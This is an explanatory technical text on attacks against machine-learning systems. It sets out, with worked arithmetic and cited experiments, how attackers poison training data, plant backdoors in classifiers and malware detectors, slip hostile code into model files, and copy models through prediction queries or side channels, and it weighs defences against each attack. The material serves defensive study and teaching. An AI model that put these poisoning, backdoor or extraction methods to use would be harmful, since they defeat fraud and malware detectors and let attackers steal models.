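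The attacker's best move is to place each point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the harmful point. Suppose the detector starts with 100 points. The first poisoned point lies at distance r from the centre and becomes one of 101, so the centre moves by r/101. The next lies on the edge of the shifted region and moves the centre by r/102. After i insertions, the centre has moved by

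r · (1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/(100 + i)) ≈ r · ln(1 + i/100)

This equals r when 1 + i/100 = e, or about 172 insertions.

Progress slows because each new point counts for less than the one before. But a detector that remembers everything also becomes slow to follow honest changes, such as a shop's move to online sales. Its operator may therefore give every new point a fixed weight of 1/100:

c′ = c + (x − c)/100

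Each poisoned point now moves the centre by r/100, so 100 suffice. The difference grows with the distance:

| Distance the centre must move | Insertions if the detector keeps every point | Insertions if each new point has weight 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| r | about 172 | 100 |
| 2r | about 639 | 200 |
| 3r | about 1,909 | 300 |

Corrupting a detector that averages only the latest 100 points takes even fewer poisoned points. Each one replaces a legitimate point near the original centre, so about 70 insertions move the centre by r.

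Kloft and Laskov also attacked a detector trained on 250 real web requests. When a new request arrived, the detector replaced the most similar stored one with it. For each of 20 exploits, the attacker had to overwrite between 0% and 35% of the stored requests before the detector accepted it.

All these figures assume that the attacker sends every new point. If the attacker supplies only a share ν of them, honest points pull the centre back. With a weight of 1/100, poison pushes the centre outward by νr/100 per new point on average. Once the centre has moved a distance d, honest points pull it back by (1 − ν)d/100. The two balance at

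d = r · ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the centre by only about 0.05r on average, however long the attack lasts. To move it by r, the attacker would need to control half the data.

This limit depends on the detector continuing to accept honest points. If the accepted region shifts far enough to exclude some of them, those points stop pulling the centre back. Kloft and Laskov propose returning the detector to a safe state and pausing its learning when the false-alarm rate exceeds a threshold. With 5% poison and a 1% threshold, the centre can move by about 0.06r on average.

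The operator of any model that keeps retraining needs to limit how much of the new data one party can supply. Weighting old data more heavily slows an attacker, but a patient one can still succeed. NIST describes the same weakness in detectors that protect industrial plants. Operators retrain them as equipment ages, so an attacker can feed in false sensor readings until a real attack looks normal. The people who tried to poison Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service also relied on those systems being continuously updated.

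### Targeting one case or group

If poisoning makes a model less accurate overall, an owner who runs ordinary accuracy tests before deployment will probably notice. An attacker who needs only a few wrong answers can avoid detection by these tests.

In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), researchers relabelled trucks as cars in the training data of a vehicle classifier. Flipping 48 labels, 0.5% of the total, made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, and overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so the 48 labels were roughly a sixth of all the truck labels. If a class makes up a share β of the data, losing it completely can lower overall accuracy by no more than β:

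accuracy loss ≤ β

Here the attack could lower overall accuracy by at most about three percentage points. The measured drop was zero, which suggests that the clean model already missed many trucks or that the poisoned one did slightly better on other vehicles. Either way, overall accuracy hid the attack, and measuring accuracy for each class would have revealed it.

The attacker can also choose a group that has no label of its own, such as recently opened accounts with one new payee. The owner would see the damage only by testing that combination of features. According to NIST, these subpopulation attacks require little knowledge of the model, and the amount of poisoned data they need is proportional to the size of the group.

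An attacker who wants to change the model's answer for one known input may only need to add a few mislabeled copies of it to the training data. An attacker who cannot choose labels needs a less direct method, such as feature collision. The attacker takes an image from the class they want the model to output and alters it slightly, so that people still label it correctly but the network represents it internally much like the chosen input. Training on the altered image then leads the model to assign the chosen input to the same class. NIST notes that researchers have tested almost all such clean-label targeted attacks only on images.

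Suya and colleagues discuss a conjecture about how many poisoned examples a model can withstand when an attack targets a single case. If the training set has N examples, and the most efficient possible learner would need n of them to get the case right, the conjectured limit is on the order of N/n. With 100,000 training examples, the limit is roughly 100 poisoned examples for a case that takes 1,000 to learn, and about 10 for a case that takes 10,000. Rare or difficult cases would therefore be the easiest to corrupt, though n is usually unknown for a real task.

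### Backdoors

A backdoored model F′ has to meet two conditions. It should agree with the clean model F on ordinary inputs, and it should give the attacker's chosen answer t whenever the trigger is present:

F′(x) = F(x)

F′(x with trigger) = t

Backdoors are hard to discover because the model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, and an ordinary test set does not contain the trigger. The attacker can also reuse the same trigger on many inputs.

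Tianyu Gu and colleagues introduced the attack in 2017 under the name BadNets. They added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to the class they wanted, so the network learned to associate the patch with that class. In one example, a yellow square on a stop sign made the model classify it as a speed-limit sign. Later researchers replaced the patch with patterns spread across the image, reflections, and physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings.

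Clean-label backdoors don't require the attacker to control the labels. NIST considers them more realistic, although they typically need more poisoned data. Suppose the bank adds a fourth feature to its fraud scorer, x₄, which is 1 if the payment reference contains the word "tuition" and 0 otherwise. A fraudster makes many large, genuine payments to new payees with that word in the reference, and investigators correctly label them honest. The other features raise the fraud score of these payments, so training reduces the loss by giving x₄ a negative weight. If the weight settles at −3, a fraudulent payment that used to score 2.0 scores −1.0 once the fraudster adds the word. Payments without the word score about the same as before.

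An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the labelled rows that a tabular foundation model reads as context. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, the attacker put a trigger into 10 of 2,000 rows of network traffic and labelled them harmless. TabPFN then accepted 95.9% of malicious traffic carrying the trigger, and TabICL accepted 99.7%. The strongest trigger set several features to 10 standard deviations above their average, which a simple range check would catch. The researchers trained XGBoost only on clean data, as a control, so its results don't show that tree models resist backdoors.

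They also tested a much weaker attacker, who could choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows the model would read but could not change them. Choosing up to 20% of the rows for their closeness to the opposite class caused no consistent loss of accuracy. Another way of choosing rows might do more harm, but the contrast with the backdoor suggests that much of its strength came from altering features and labels.

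### Backdoors in malware detectors

Security companies buy many of their training files from platforms where anyone can submit a program for antivirus engines to label. An attacker can submit harmless programs that contain a trigger, wait for the companies to train on them, and later put the same trigger into malware. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) tested this clean-label attack on detectors for Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps.

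The attackers chose the trigger with SHAP, a method that divides a model's score into a contribution from each feature. One strategy assigned values that offered no clear evidence either way to the features that most influenced the model's decisions, so there was little evidence to counteract the poisoned files. Another strategy used a combination of values that already occurred together in many harmless programs, so that the poisoned files resembled those programs.

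The main experiment used 600,000 Windows files, each described by 2,351 features, and a model made of boosted decision trees. The poison was 6,000 harmless files, 1% of the training data, each containing an eight-feature trigger. The poisoned model detected less than 3% of the triggered malware that a clean model had caught. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. Even when only 0.25% of the training data was poisoned, the model detected less than half of the triggered malware. Attacking a neural network required larger triggers. The network detected about 5% of triggered malware with a 32-feature trigger and 0.75% with a 128-feature trigger.

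These attackers could set features freely, but in a real Windows file, many features depend on one another or come from a one-way calculation. Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that their software could reliably control. The table shows how much this limit reduced the attack's success.

| Detector and attacker | Poison | Triggered malware still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, trees, any features | 1% | under 3% |
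| Windows, trees, 17 controllable features | 1% | 55.8% |
| The same, with a trigger that blends in | 1% | 83.2% |
| PDF, random forest, 30-feature trigger | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Android, linear model, 30-feature trigger | 2% | 42.9% |

Restricted to the 17 features, the attack on the Windows tree model was about as strong with 2% poison as the unrestricted attack was with 1%. The weakest attacker used a trigger that blended in, knew only 20% of the training data and had to prepare the trigger on a surrogate model. Detection of triggered malware then fell by about 11% with 1% poison and about 40% with 4%.

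Adding the trigger also broke some programs. All the harmless files that Severi and colleagues altered kept their labels in a test environment, but the malware kept its malicious function in only 61–66% of cases. An attacker can discard the broken copies, so this makes the attack more work but doesn't prevent it.

### Updates and models from other people

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each organisation, called a client, trains on its own records and sends the resulting weight changes to a server, which combines them. A malicious client can poison its own data or send false changes directly.

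Suppose the server averages the changes from ten clients. For one weight, nine honest clients each send +0.1. If the tenth sends −5.9, the average becomes

(9 × 0.1 − 5.9) / 10 = −0.5

so a single client has reversed the direction of training. The server can resist this by taking the median, which remains +0.1, or by clipping every change to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, which gives an average of +0.07. But an attacker who knows the rule can send changes that stay within it. NIST reports that determined attackers can get past many of these aggregation rules by building the rules into the attack.

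Degrading the whole shared model usually requires control of many clients. A backdoor can need fewer, but it tends to fade if the malicious clients stop taking part. It lasts longer when the attacker puts it in weights that honest clients rarely use. *BRFID* (2026), a proposal for federated intrusion detection, considers a much less capable attacker, a single client that flips labels in its own data without knowing the global model, the server's rule or anyone else's records. The client could be a company whose labelling system somebody has tampered with.

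An organisation that downloads a finished model faces two risks. The weights may contain a backdoor that makes the model give wrong answers when the trigger appears. The model file may also contain hostile code that runs as soon as someone opens it and can let the attacker take over the computer, even if the model never makes a prediction.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes several cases of hostile code. Many developers save models with pickle, a Python format that can run commands when a program loads the file. In early 2024, investigators found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face that exploited this, and others turned up in early 2025. The Keras library had a similar weakness in its Lambda layers, which let developers attach their own code to a model. Later versions added a safe mode,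 but an attacker could bypass it with a file in the older format. In late 2022, somebody uploaded a hostile package called torchtriton, which had the same name as a component of the PyTorch library. Some installations fetched the false package, which stole files and user details.

A downloaded model file can contain malicious code or poisoned weights, and these risks need different checks. A file format that stores only numbers, or a loader that does not run code, protects the computer but does not address poisoned weights. A digital signature confirms who published the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the publisher may have trained on poisoned data without knowing. Retraining a downloaded model on clean data may not remove a backdoor. NIST describes latent backdoors designed to survive when the new owner retrains only the last few layers.

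### How realistic is the access?

NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some influence over training. The difficulty depends on where the data come from. Malware platforms accept files from strangers, and fraud models are trained on customers' payments. In both cases the attacker can supply examples but usually not labels. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists three ways an attacker might alter the labels: tampering with labelling software, working inside a data supplier, or taking part in collaborative training.

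Attackers can also corrupt public data sets. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images separately. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that some of the domains on these lists had expired. Anyone who buys one controls what later developers download from it, while the list looks unchanged. NIST cites this work as evidence that an attacker with little money could control part of a public data set. The method poses little direct threat to a bank that trains on its own payment data, but it matters more to a company that builds an image classifier on a base model trained on web data.

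Percentages can make an attack look easier than it is. In the malware experiment, 1% meant 6,000 files. Severi and colleagues say that security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, so an attacker who needed the same share would have to submit between 100,000 and several million programs. By contrast, 0.5% of the rows supplied to a tabular foundation model was only 10 rows. Small data sets and rare classes are therefore the most exposed, if the attacker can reach them.

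An attacker who has already broken into a company may have easier options than poisoning its training data. Smith and Ingram argue that, with such access, attacking the software around a model is often more practical than a mathematical attack. An intruder who can edit a million training records can probably also change the model's weights or its decision threshold. Poisoning is more useful to outsiders who can contribute data but can't get into the systems that process it.

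### Do the defences work?

Data sanitisation means removing suspicious examples before training. One early method, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains a model with and without an example and discards the example if including it lowers accuracy. This works for detecting attacks that damage the whole model, but is much less likely to catch a backdoor, which leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. Other methods look for outliers or for clusters of unusually similar examples.

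Severi and colleagues tested three such methods on their poisoned malware data. An isolation forest, which flags examples that a few random splits separate from the rest, was the most successful. On the tree model, it removed all 6,000 poisoned files for the stronger of the two independent triggers, along with 11,480 harmless ones. Detection of triggered malware then rose from 55.8% to 99.2%. But it caught only 204 of the 6,000 files whose trigger blended in, and detection rose only from 83.2% to 83.7%.

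The blended trigger was also much less effective to begin with, so the defence still forced the attacker to accept a weaker attack to escape notice. But the test favoured the defender, who knew the attacker would use the most influential features and searched only the top 32. When the isolation forest searched all the features, it found about 1% of the poison.

A trimmed loss removes examples during training. The developer chooses a number m and looks for both the weights and the m training examples that give the lowest total loss:

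minimise over w and S: the sum of L(w, xᵢ, yᵢ) over i in S, where S contains m examples

In practice, the training program fits the model, sets aside the examples with the largest losses, and repeats. The fraudulent payment mislabelled as honest has a loss of 2.13, compared with 0.13 for the correct label, so it would be one of the first removed. But an honest customer's unusual payment could have the same loss, and removing it would teach the model to block customers like that one. Trimming also works poorly against poison that the model has already learned to fit, because those examples have low losses.

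Trigger reconstruction examines the finished model. For each class t, the defender searches for the smallest pattern δ that makes the model assign almost any input to that class:

minimise L(x + δ, t) + c · ‖δ‖, averaged over many inputs x

One way to detect a backdoor is to find, for each class, the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other inputs to that class. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the others, that pattern may be a trigger. Neural Cleanse, the first method to do this, assumes a fixed pattern, so it can miss a trigger that moves or changes with the input. It also relies on comparing many classes, and a malware detector has only two. Another approach is to train a second model to recognise backdoored models, but this requires first building thousands of clean and backdoored models as examples.

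Partitioned ensembles offer a guarantee. The developer splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned example falls into one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result can't change as long as the number of poisoned examples is less than

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 to block a payment. Nineteen poisoned examples could at worst change the vote to 51 to 49, so the bank still blocks it. The guarantee holds for any kind of poisoned example, including those used in clean-label backdoor attacks.

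The drawback is that each model is trained on only a small part of the data. To guarantee one answer against the 6,000 poisoned files in the malware experiment, the winning class would need a lead of more than 12,000 votes. That would take more than 12,000 models, each trained on fewer than 50 of the 600,000 files, and such models would probably be too inaccurate to use. The method is therefore practical against tens of poisoned examples, but not thousands. Differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record, can also reduce the effect of poisoning, usually with some loss of accuracy.

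Detection has a more basic limit. According to NIST, Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues found that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless the defender makes a further assumption about the attack. In the "tuition" example, an honest university might produce exactly the same records as the fraudster, with large payments to new payees and the same word in the reference. A program that uses only the records must treat them the same way in both cases. Removing them would discard useful evidence about real students, but keeping them may leave a backdoor in place.

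Khaddaj and colleagues developed a method to find and remove the training examples that carry a backdoor, assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Attackers can try to break this assumption with a weaker trigger, but the malware results suggest that a weaker trigger may also fool the model less often.

Provenance, a record of where each example came from and who has handled it, adds information that the examples don't contain. If all the "tuition" payments come from accounts opened on the same day, the bank has a reason to investigate them. Provenance also helps after an attack. Forensic methods can trace a wrong answer back to the training examples that caused it, and the model's owner can then remove everything from the same source. Provenance helps less when the attacker spreads the poison over many apparently unrelated accounts. Limiting each customer's share of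 the training data has the same weakness, unless the bank can work out which accounts belong to the same person.

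## How can a model be copied through its own predictions?

An attacker can extract a model just by querying it, because every prediction gives some information about its weights. Poisoning, by contrast, requires some influence over the model's training.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts extraction attacks by how closely the copy must match the original.

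| Aim | What the copy must do | Who wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Give the right answer as often as possible | A thief who wants to use or sell the model |
| Fidelity | Give the same answers as the original, right or wrong | An attacker preparing evasion or a privacy attack |
| Functional equivalence | Give the same output for every possible input | An attacker who wants to study the model as if from the inside |

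Suppose the bank's fraud model and a copy each classify 95% of payments correctly. They agree on every payment if they make the same mistakes, but on only 90% if their mistakes never overlap. A thief setting up a rival fraud-detection service could use either copy, or one that corrects the bank's mistakes. A fraudster looking for payments that the bank wrongly allows needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the bank's model.

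### Solving for the weights

The fraudster can also copy the model exactly from the four probabilities used to find the scorer's gradient. The arithmetic is easiest if the bank's system accepts any three numbers, because the queries can then consist of zeros and ones. As before, the fraudster converts each probability back to a score (the log-odds).

| Query (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Probability | Log-odds | What the fraudster learns |
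|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.269 | −1.0 | The constant is −1.0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.550 | 0.2 | The weight on payment size is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.142 | −1.8 | The weight on account age is −1.8 + 1.0 = −0.8 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.500 | 0.0 | The weight on new payees is 0.0 + 1.0 = 1.0 |

The fraudster now has the whole model. Nobody can make a payment of zero, but any four payments will work as long as they give four independent equations. As Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, a logistic model with d features takes d + 1 queries to copy, however many records its owner used to train it.

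Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places barely helps, because the queries are a full unit apart. The fraudster sees 0.27, 0.55, 0.14 and 0.50 and calculates

z = 1.20x₁ − 0.82x₂ + 0.99x₃ − 0.99

For a six-month-old account with no new payee and a usual payment of £100, this copy predicts that payments of up to £117.54 will get through. The true limit is £116.67.

If the bank returns only "allowed" or "blocked", the fraudster can fix the account age and the number of new payees, then search for the limit, the payment size at which the answer changes. Twelve queries, each halving the range between 0 and 4, locate it to within 0.001. The limit is 0.833 for a new account with no new payees, 1.5 for a one-year-old account with no new payees, and 0.667 for a one-year-old account with one new payee. A year of account age therefore raises the limit by 0.667, and a new payee lowers it by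 0.833. These amounts are the sizes of the weights on account age and new payees, each divided by the weight on payment size.

The attack now takes 36 queries instead of four. The copy makes the same decisions as the bank's model, apart from tiny errors at the boundary. It can't reproduce the probabilities, because multiplying all the weights and the constant by the same positive number changes every probability except 0.5 without changing any decision.

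### Commercial prediction services

Tramèr and colleagues tried such attacks on cloud services that let customers upload data, train a model and pay for each prediction. They trained target models in their own accounts, then copied them through the public interface. The copies gave the same predictions as the originals on every input the researchers tested.

| Service | Model | Data | Queries | Time |
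|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit applications | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the two logistic models cost 7 and 15 cents to copy.

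A decision tree has no weights to solve for, so the researchers used the confidence value in each answer to identify the leaf, the end point an input reaches after the tree's last question. If changing one feature changes the confidence value, the input has reached a different leaf, and a binary search finds the threshold between the two. BigML also accepted queries with missing features and returned the value for the point in the tree where a missing feature was needed. This let the researchers work down from the first question, which cut the queries needed for a tree with 318 leaves from 101,057 to 29,609.

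Hiding the confidence values didn't prevent copying, but it increased the number of queries needed. For two-class linear models, the average rose from 41 queries to about 2,050. Copying a neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries when it returned probabilities, and the copy matched the original on 99.96% of test inputs. With labels only, Tramèr and colleagues used an average of 108,200 queries per network and reached 99.16% agreement.

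The target models were small, and nobody was watching for an attack. The experiments therefore show how much an attacker could learn through the interfaces in 2016, but not whether the attack could have gone unnoticed. Outside the laboratory, researchers have also copied Proofpoint's email filter.

### Training a copy on the answers

Large networks have too many weights for this kind of equation solving. Instead, attackers usually run inputs through the target and train a new network on those inputs and the target's predictions. The inputs may come from a public data set that resembles the target's training data, or the attacker may generate them.

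Active learning reduces the number of queries by choosing informative inputs. The attacker trains a rough copy, queries the target on the inputs where the copy is least certain, and retrains the copy with the results. For linear models that returned only labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 827 queries to match the target on more than 99% of inputs, less than half the number needed with line searches. On neural networks, the method did little better than random queries.

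Attackers can also train a copy on inputs they never send to the target model. Jagielski and colleagues used a semi-supervised method, in which the copy trains on a few images labelled by the target and guesses labels for the rest. The target classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 95.75% accuracy.

| Queries | Accuracy, labelled images only | Accuracy, with unlabelled images too | Fidelity, with unlabelled images too |
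|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.35% | 87.98% | 88.79% |
| 1,000 | 73.47% | 90.63% | 91.39% |
| 4,000 | 86.51% | 93.29% | 93.99% |

These low query counts depend on the generous assumption that the attacker already had all 50,000 of the target's training images and lacked only the labels. An attacker with poorer data would probably need more queries.

The same researchers then copied an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The attacker had ImageNet's 1.3 million images without their labels and queried the classifier on all of them. The best copy included the right class among its five best guesses for 94.26% of test images, compared with 93.70% for a network of the same design trained on ImageNet's ordinary labels and 97.2% for the target. The attacker gained better labels for the images it already had, but only a small part of what the target had learned from the billion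 others.

Randomness in training also limits the fidelity of learned copies. Training starts from random weights and processes examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. On pictures of clothing, a copy trained on the same images as the target agreed with it on 93.4% of test images. Using the same starting weights and example order raised this only to 93.7%, because calculations on graphics processors also vary slightly from run to run.

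Agreement was much lower, at 67.1% and 73.6%, on images altered with FGSM to fool the target. A copy that closely matches the target on ordinary test data can therefore be a poor guide to how the target behaves on the altered inputs used in evasion.

But an attacker may not need a very close copy of a model to evade it. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Nicolas Papernot's group built surrogates that agreed with their targets about 80% of the time and found that adversarial examples made with the surrogates still fooled the targets with high probability.

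### Recovering a network's weights

A different group of attacks calculates the weights of a neural network directly. Most of them work on networks of ReLU neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. The network's output therefore changes in straight lines, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off.

Take a network with a single neuron:

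f(x₁, x₂) = 0.5 · max(0, 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 3)

The attacker sets x₂ to 0 and raises x₁. The output stays at zero until x₁ reaches 1.5, then rises by 1 for each unit. At the bend, the slope for x₁ jumps by 1 and the slope for x₂ jumps by 2, so the neuron's weights must be in the ratio 1 to 2. The position of the bend gives the constant, and the attacker can write down

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.5)

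This is the same function with different weights. No query could distinguish the two sets of weights, so the most an attacker can get from the outputs alone is a functionally equivalent model. In a larger network, the other neurons have the same slope on both sides of the bend, so they cancel out when the attacker subtracts one slope from the other. The attacker then needs more queries to work out which side of the bend each neuron is active on, a step called sign recovery.

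Jagielski and colleagues applied this method to networks with one hidden layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended it to deeper networks by comparing a network with a cipher whose key is its weights. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and then attack the second layer.

| Attack | Network | Queries | Match with the original |
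|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | One hidden layer, 12,500 parameters | 150,000 | Same label on every test digit |
| Jagielski and colleagues | One hidden layer, 100,000 parameters | 1.2 million | Same label on 99.98% of test digits |
| Carlini and colleagues | One hidden layer, 100,480 parameters | 3.0 million | Outputs differ by less than 10⁻⁷ |
| Carlini and colleagues | Two hidden layers, 4,020 parameters | 370,000 | Outputs differ by less than 10⁻¹² |

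Jagielski and colleagues then combined direct recovery with training, which corrected some of the numerical errors, and copied networks with up to 400,000 parameters. PGD attacks prepared on these copies worked against the originals every time.

This precision depends on several assumptions. Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the network's architecture, could submit any numbers as input and saw the raw output to 64-bit precision. They also assumed that the network used ReLU neurons, the only assumption they considered essential. The running time of their attack could also grow exponentially with the size of the network, an obstacle that *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) set out to remove. "Polynomial" means that the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size. This is much slower than exponential growth, but the work can still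 be substantial.

Real services rarely reveal raw outputs, so researchers turned to attacks that use only labels. The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker collects many of these bends, groups those caused by the same neuron, and uses their positions and directions to calculate that neuron's weights. A group that included Carlini published a polynomial-time version in 2025, but they used white-box access when they tested sign recovery on trained networks.

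*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) then found a gap in the method. Some neurons are active for almost every input, and the attacker can't see such a neuron's bend until an input switches it off. Finding that input gets exponentially harder as networks get deeper, and skipping the neuron leaves an error in the copy. The paper proposed recovering the missing weights from the next layer instead.

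In September 2026, the same team reported the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). The attack determines the signs from bends already collected, without further queries. The team copied networks that classify digits and clothing, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, so the figure doesn't directly measure agreement on real images.

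Sign recovery alone also worked on a larger network, with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, where it got 506 of 510 signs right. *Normal Alignment* (2026) improves this step with another method, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses attackers who don't know the network's architecture. The networks in the complete label-only attack had at most 96 hidden neurons, so the published results are still far from copying a modern image classifier this way.

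### If copying is NP-hard, why do these attacks work?

The NIST report appears to contradict these results. Vassilev and colleagues write that Jagielski's group proved that extracting functionally equivalent models is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

The theorem itself covers a narrower problem, checking whether two networks are equivalent when their weights are already known. In the proof, one network always outputs zero. The other does too, except on inputs that solve a puzzle known to be hard, which is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Anyone who could always tell whether the networks differed could also tell whether the puzzle had a solution.

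A separate theorem deals with the number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks that output zero everywhere except inside a small box. If the box depends on k inputs and each can take p values, finding it takes on the order of

pᵏ queries

in the worst case. With four pixels of 256 values each, that is about 4.3 billion, even though the network needs layers of only 12 neurons.

Both theorems are about the networks that are hardest to copy. An attack that fails on those can still succeed on networks produced by ordinary training, whose neurons mostly switch on or off at inputs an attacker can find. Trained networks with neurons that are almost always active are closer to the hard cases.

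The theorems limit what an attacker can claim. A copy that agrees with the original on 10,000 test images might still differ from it in a small box of the input space that contains none of those images. A thief or a fraudster would rarely care about this difference, but the original's owner can use such a box to hide a watermark.

### Reading the hardware

Some attackers can observe the computer running the model as well as the model's answers. The computer's power use, electromagnetic emissions and memory access times, known as side channels, vary with the calculation and can reveal the weights. Lejla Batina and colleagues recovered the weights of a digit classifier from electromagnetic measurements with an average error of 0.0025. Jagielski and colleagues used only queries and were over two thousand times more precise on a network of similar size, but their method was limited to networks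 with one hidden layer, while the side-channel attack worked at essentially any depth. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on larger image networks that uses Rowhammer, a way of disturbing computer memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells.

These attacks usually require access to the device itself or a program running on the same machine. They matter most for models inside products that customers own, where limits on an online service don't apply.

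### Can the owner prevent copying?

A limit on queries protects large models far better than small ones. If each account may send 1,000 queries a day, an attacker would need 100 accounts for a month to send the three million queries required to copy the 100,480-parameter network. Copying the fraud scorer takes only four queries, fewer than many honest customers would make. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around both query limits and the detection of suspicious queries.

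Long runs of almost identical inputs can reveal attacks that recover weights directly, just as they can reveal query-based evasion. But queries from someone training a copy on ordinary photographs look like any other customer's. Jagielski and colleagues note that attackers who choose all their inputs in advance get past detectors that analyse query patterns.

Owners can also make each answer less informative. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on attacks against logistic models with several classes. Rounding to two or three places weakened these attacks, but they still did much better than attacks using only labels. Rounding was more effective for most of the classification trees, because it gave different leaves the same confidence value, so the attacker couldn't tell them apart. On ImageNet, returning only the five highest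 probabilities changed the accuracy of the learned copies by less than 0.3 percentage points.

The fraudster can average away random noise. If the bank adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each log-odds score, the average of 100 answers has an error of about 0.02. Returning the same noisy answer whenever a payment is repeated doesn't prevent this, because the fraudster can submit 100 different payments and fit a line through the results. Noise that never changes a decision also can't stop an attack that uses only decisions. To stop that attack with noise, the bank would sometimes have to block honest payments or allow fraudulent ones.

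Differential privacy doesn't prevent copying either, because it protects the training records, not the model. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training program that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The resulting model reveals nothing about anyone's records, but an attacker can copy it immediately.

Jagielski and colleagues acknowledged that limiting the information in each answer would defeat their direct attack. Later label-only attacks remove some of that protection for small networks. Researchers have also begun to design training methods specifically to prevent weight recovery. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) already presents an attack on the first of these methods, Train to Defend.

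*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists watermarking among the main defences. A watermark can help the owner prove that a model was copied, though it doesn't prevent the copying. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a set of secret inputs and later tries those inputs on a suspected copy. Suppose a ten-class model has 100 secret inputs, each assigned a random answer. An independent model would match about ten by chance, so a model that matches 90 is almost certainly a copy.

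A functionally equivalent copy would keep the watermark, but a learned copy might not. If the attacker trains on ordinary inputs and the unusual answers appear only on the secret ones, the training data contains no examples of those answers for the copy to learn from. An owner can try to tie the watermark to the model's ordinary behaviour, but this may reduce accuracy. The owner also needs to be able to query the suspected copy to check for the watermark. The owner can test a rival's public service, but a fraudster who uses a copy only to practise evasion has no reason to give anyone else access.

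### Is copying cheaper than training?

For a thief who trains a copy on the target's answers, the saving comes mainly from the labels. Both an honest developer and a thief have to gather inputs and pay for the computing. Copying is cheaper when

q · c < n · l

where q is the number of queries, c the price of each, n the number of labels an honest developer would need and l the cost of each label. At Amazon's 2016 price, the 4,000 queries in the CIFAR-10 experiment would cost 40 cents. If people charged one cent per image, the same number of labels would cost $40. Asking about all 1.3 million ImageNet images would cost $130 instead of $13,000, though the copy would still fall short of the original.

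Stealing a digit classifier by recovering its weights makes little sense if the attacker only wants a working classifier. The largest attack by Carlini and colleagues used three million queries, while anyone can download the 60,000 labelled training images in the MNIST data set. An attacker would make that many queries to get a nearly perfect copy for use in another attack.

The fraud scorer's labels, by contrast, come from investigations and reported losses, which an outsider can't buy at a cent each, yet an outsider can recover its weights with four queries. A thief therefore saves the most by copying simple models trained on expensive private records. The copy goes out of date when the bank retrains on new kinds of fraud, but another four queries will update it.

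## What can predictions reveal about the people in the training data?

A model's predictions can reveal whose records the developer used to train it. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Sometimes the answer is harmless. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that if the data cover a whole population, as a census does, everyone is already known to be a member. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives a more damaging example of a model that uses blood tests to predict how well an immunotherapy for cancer will work. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

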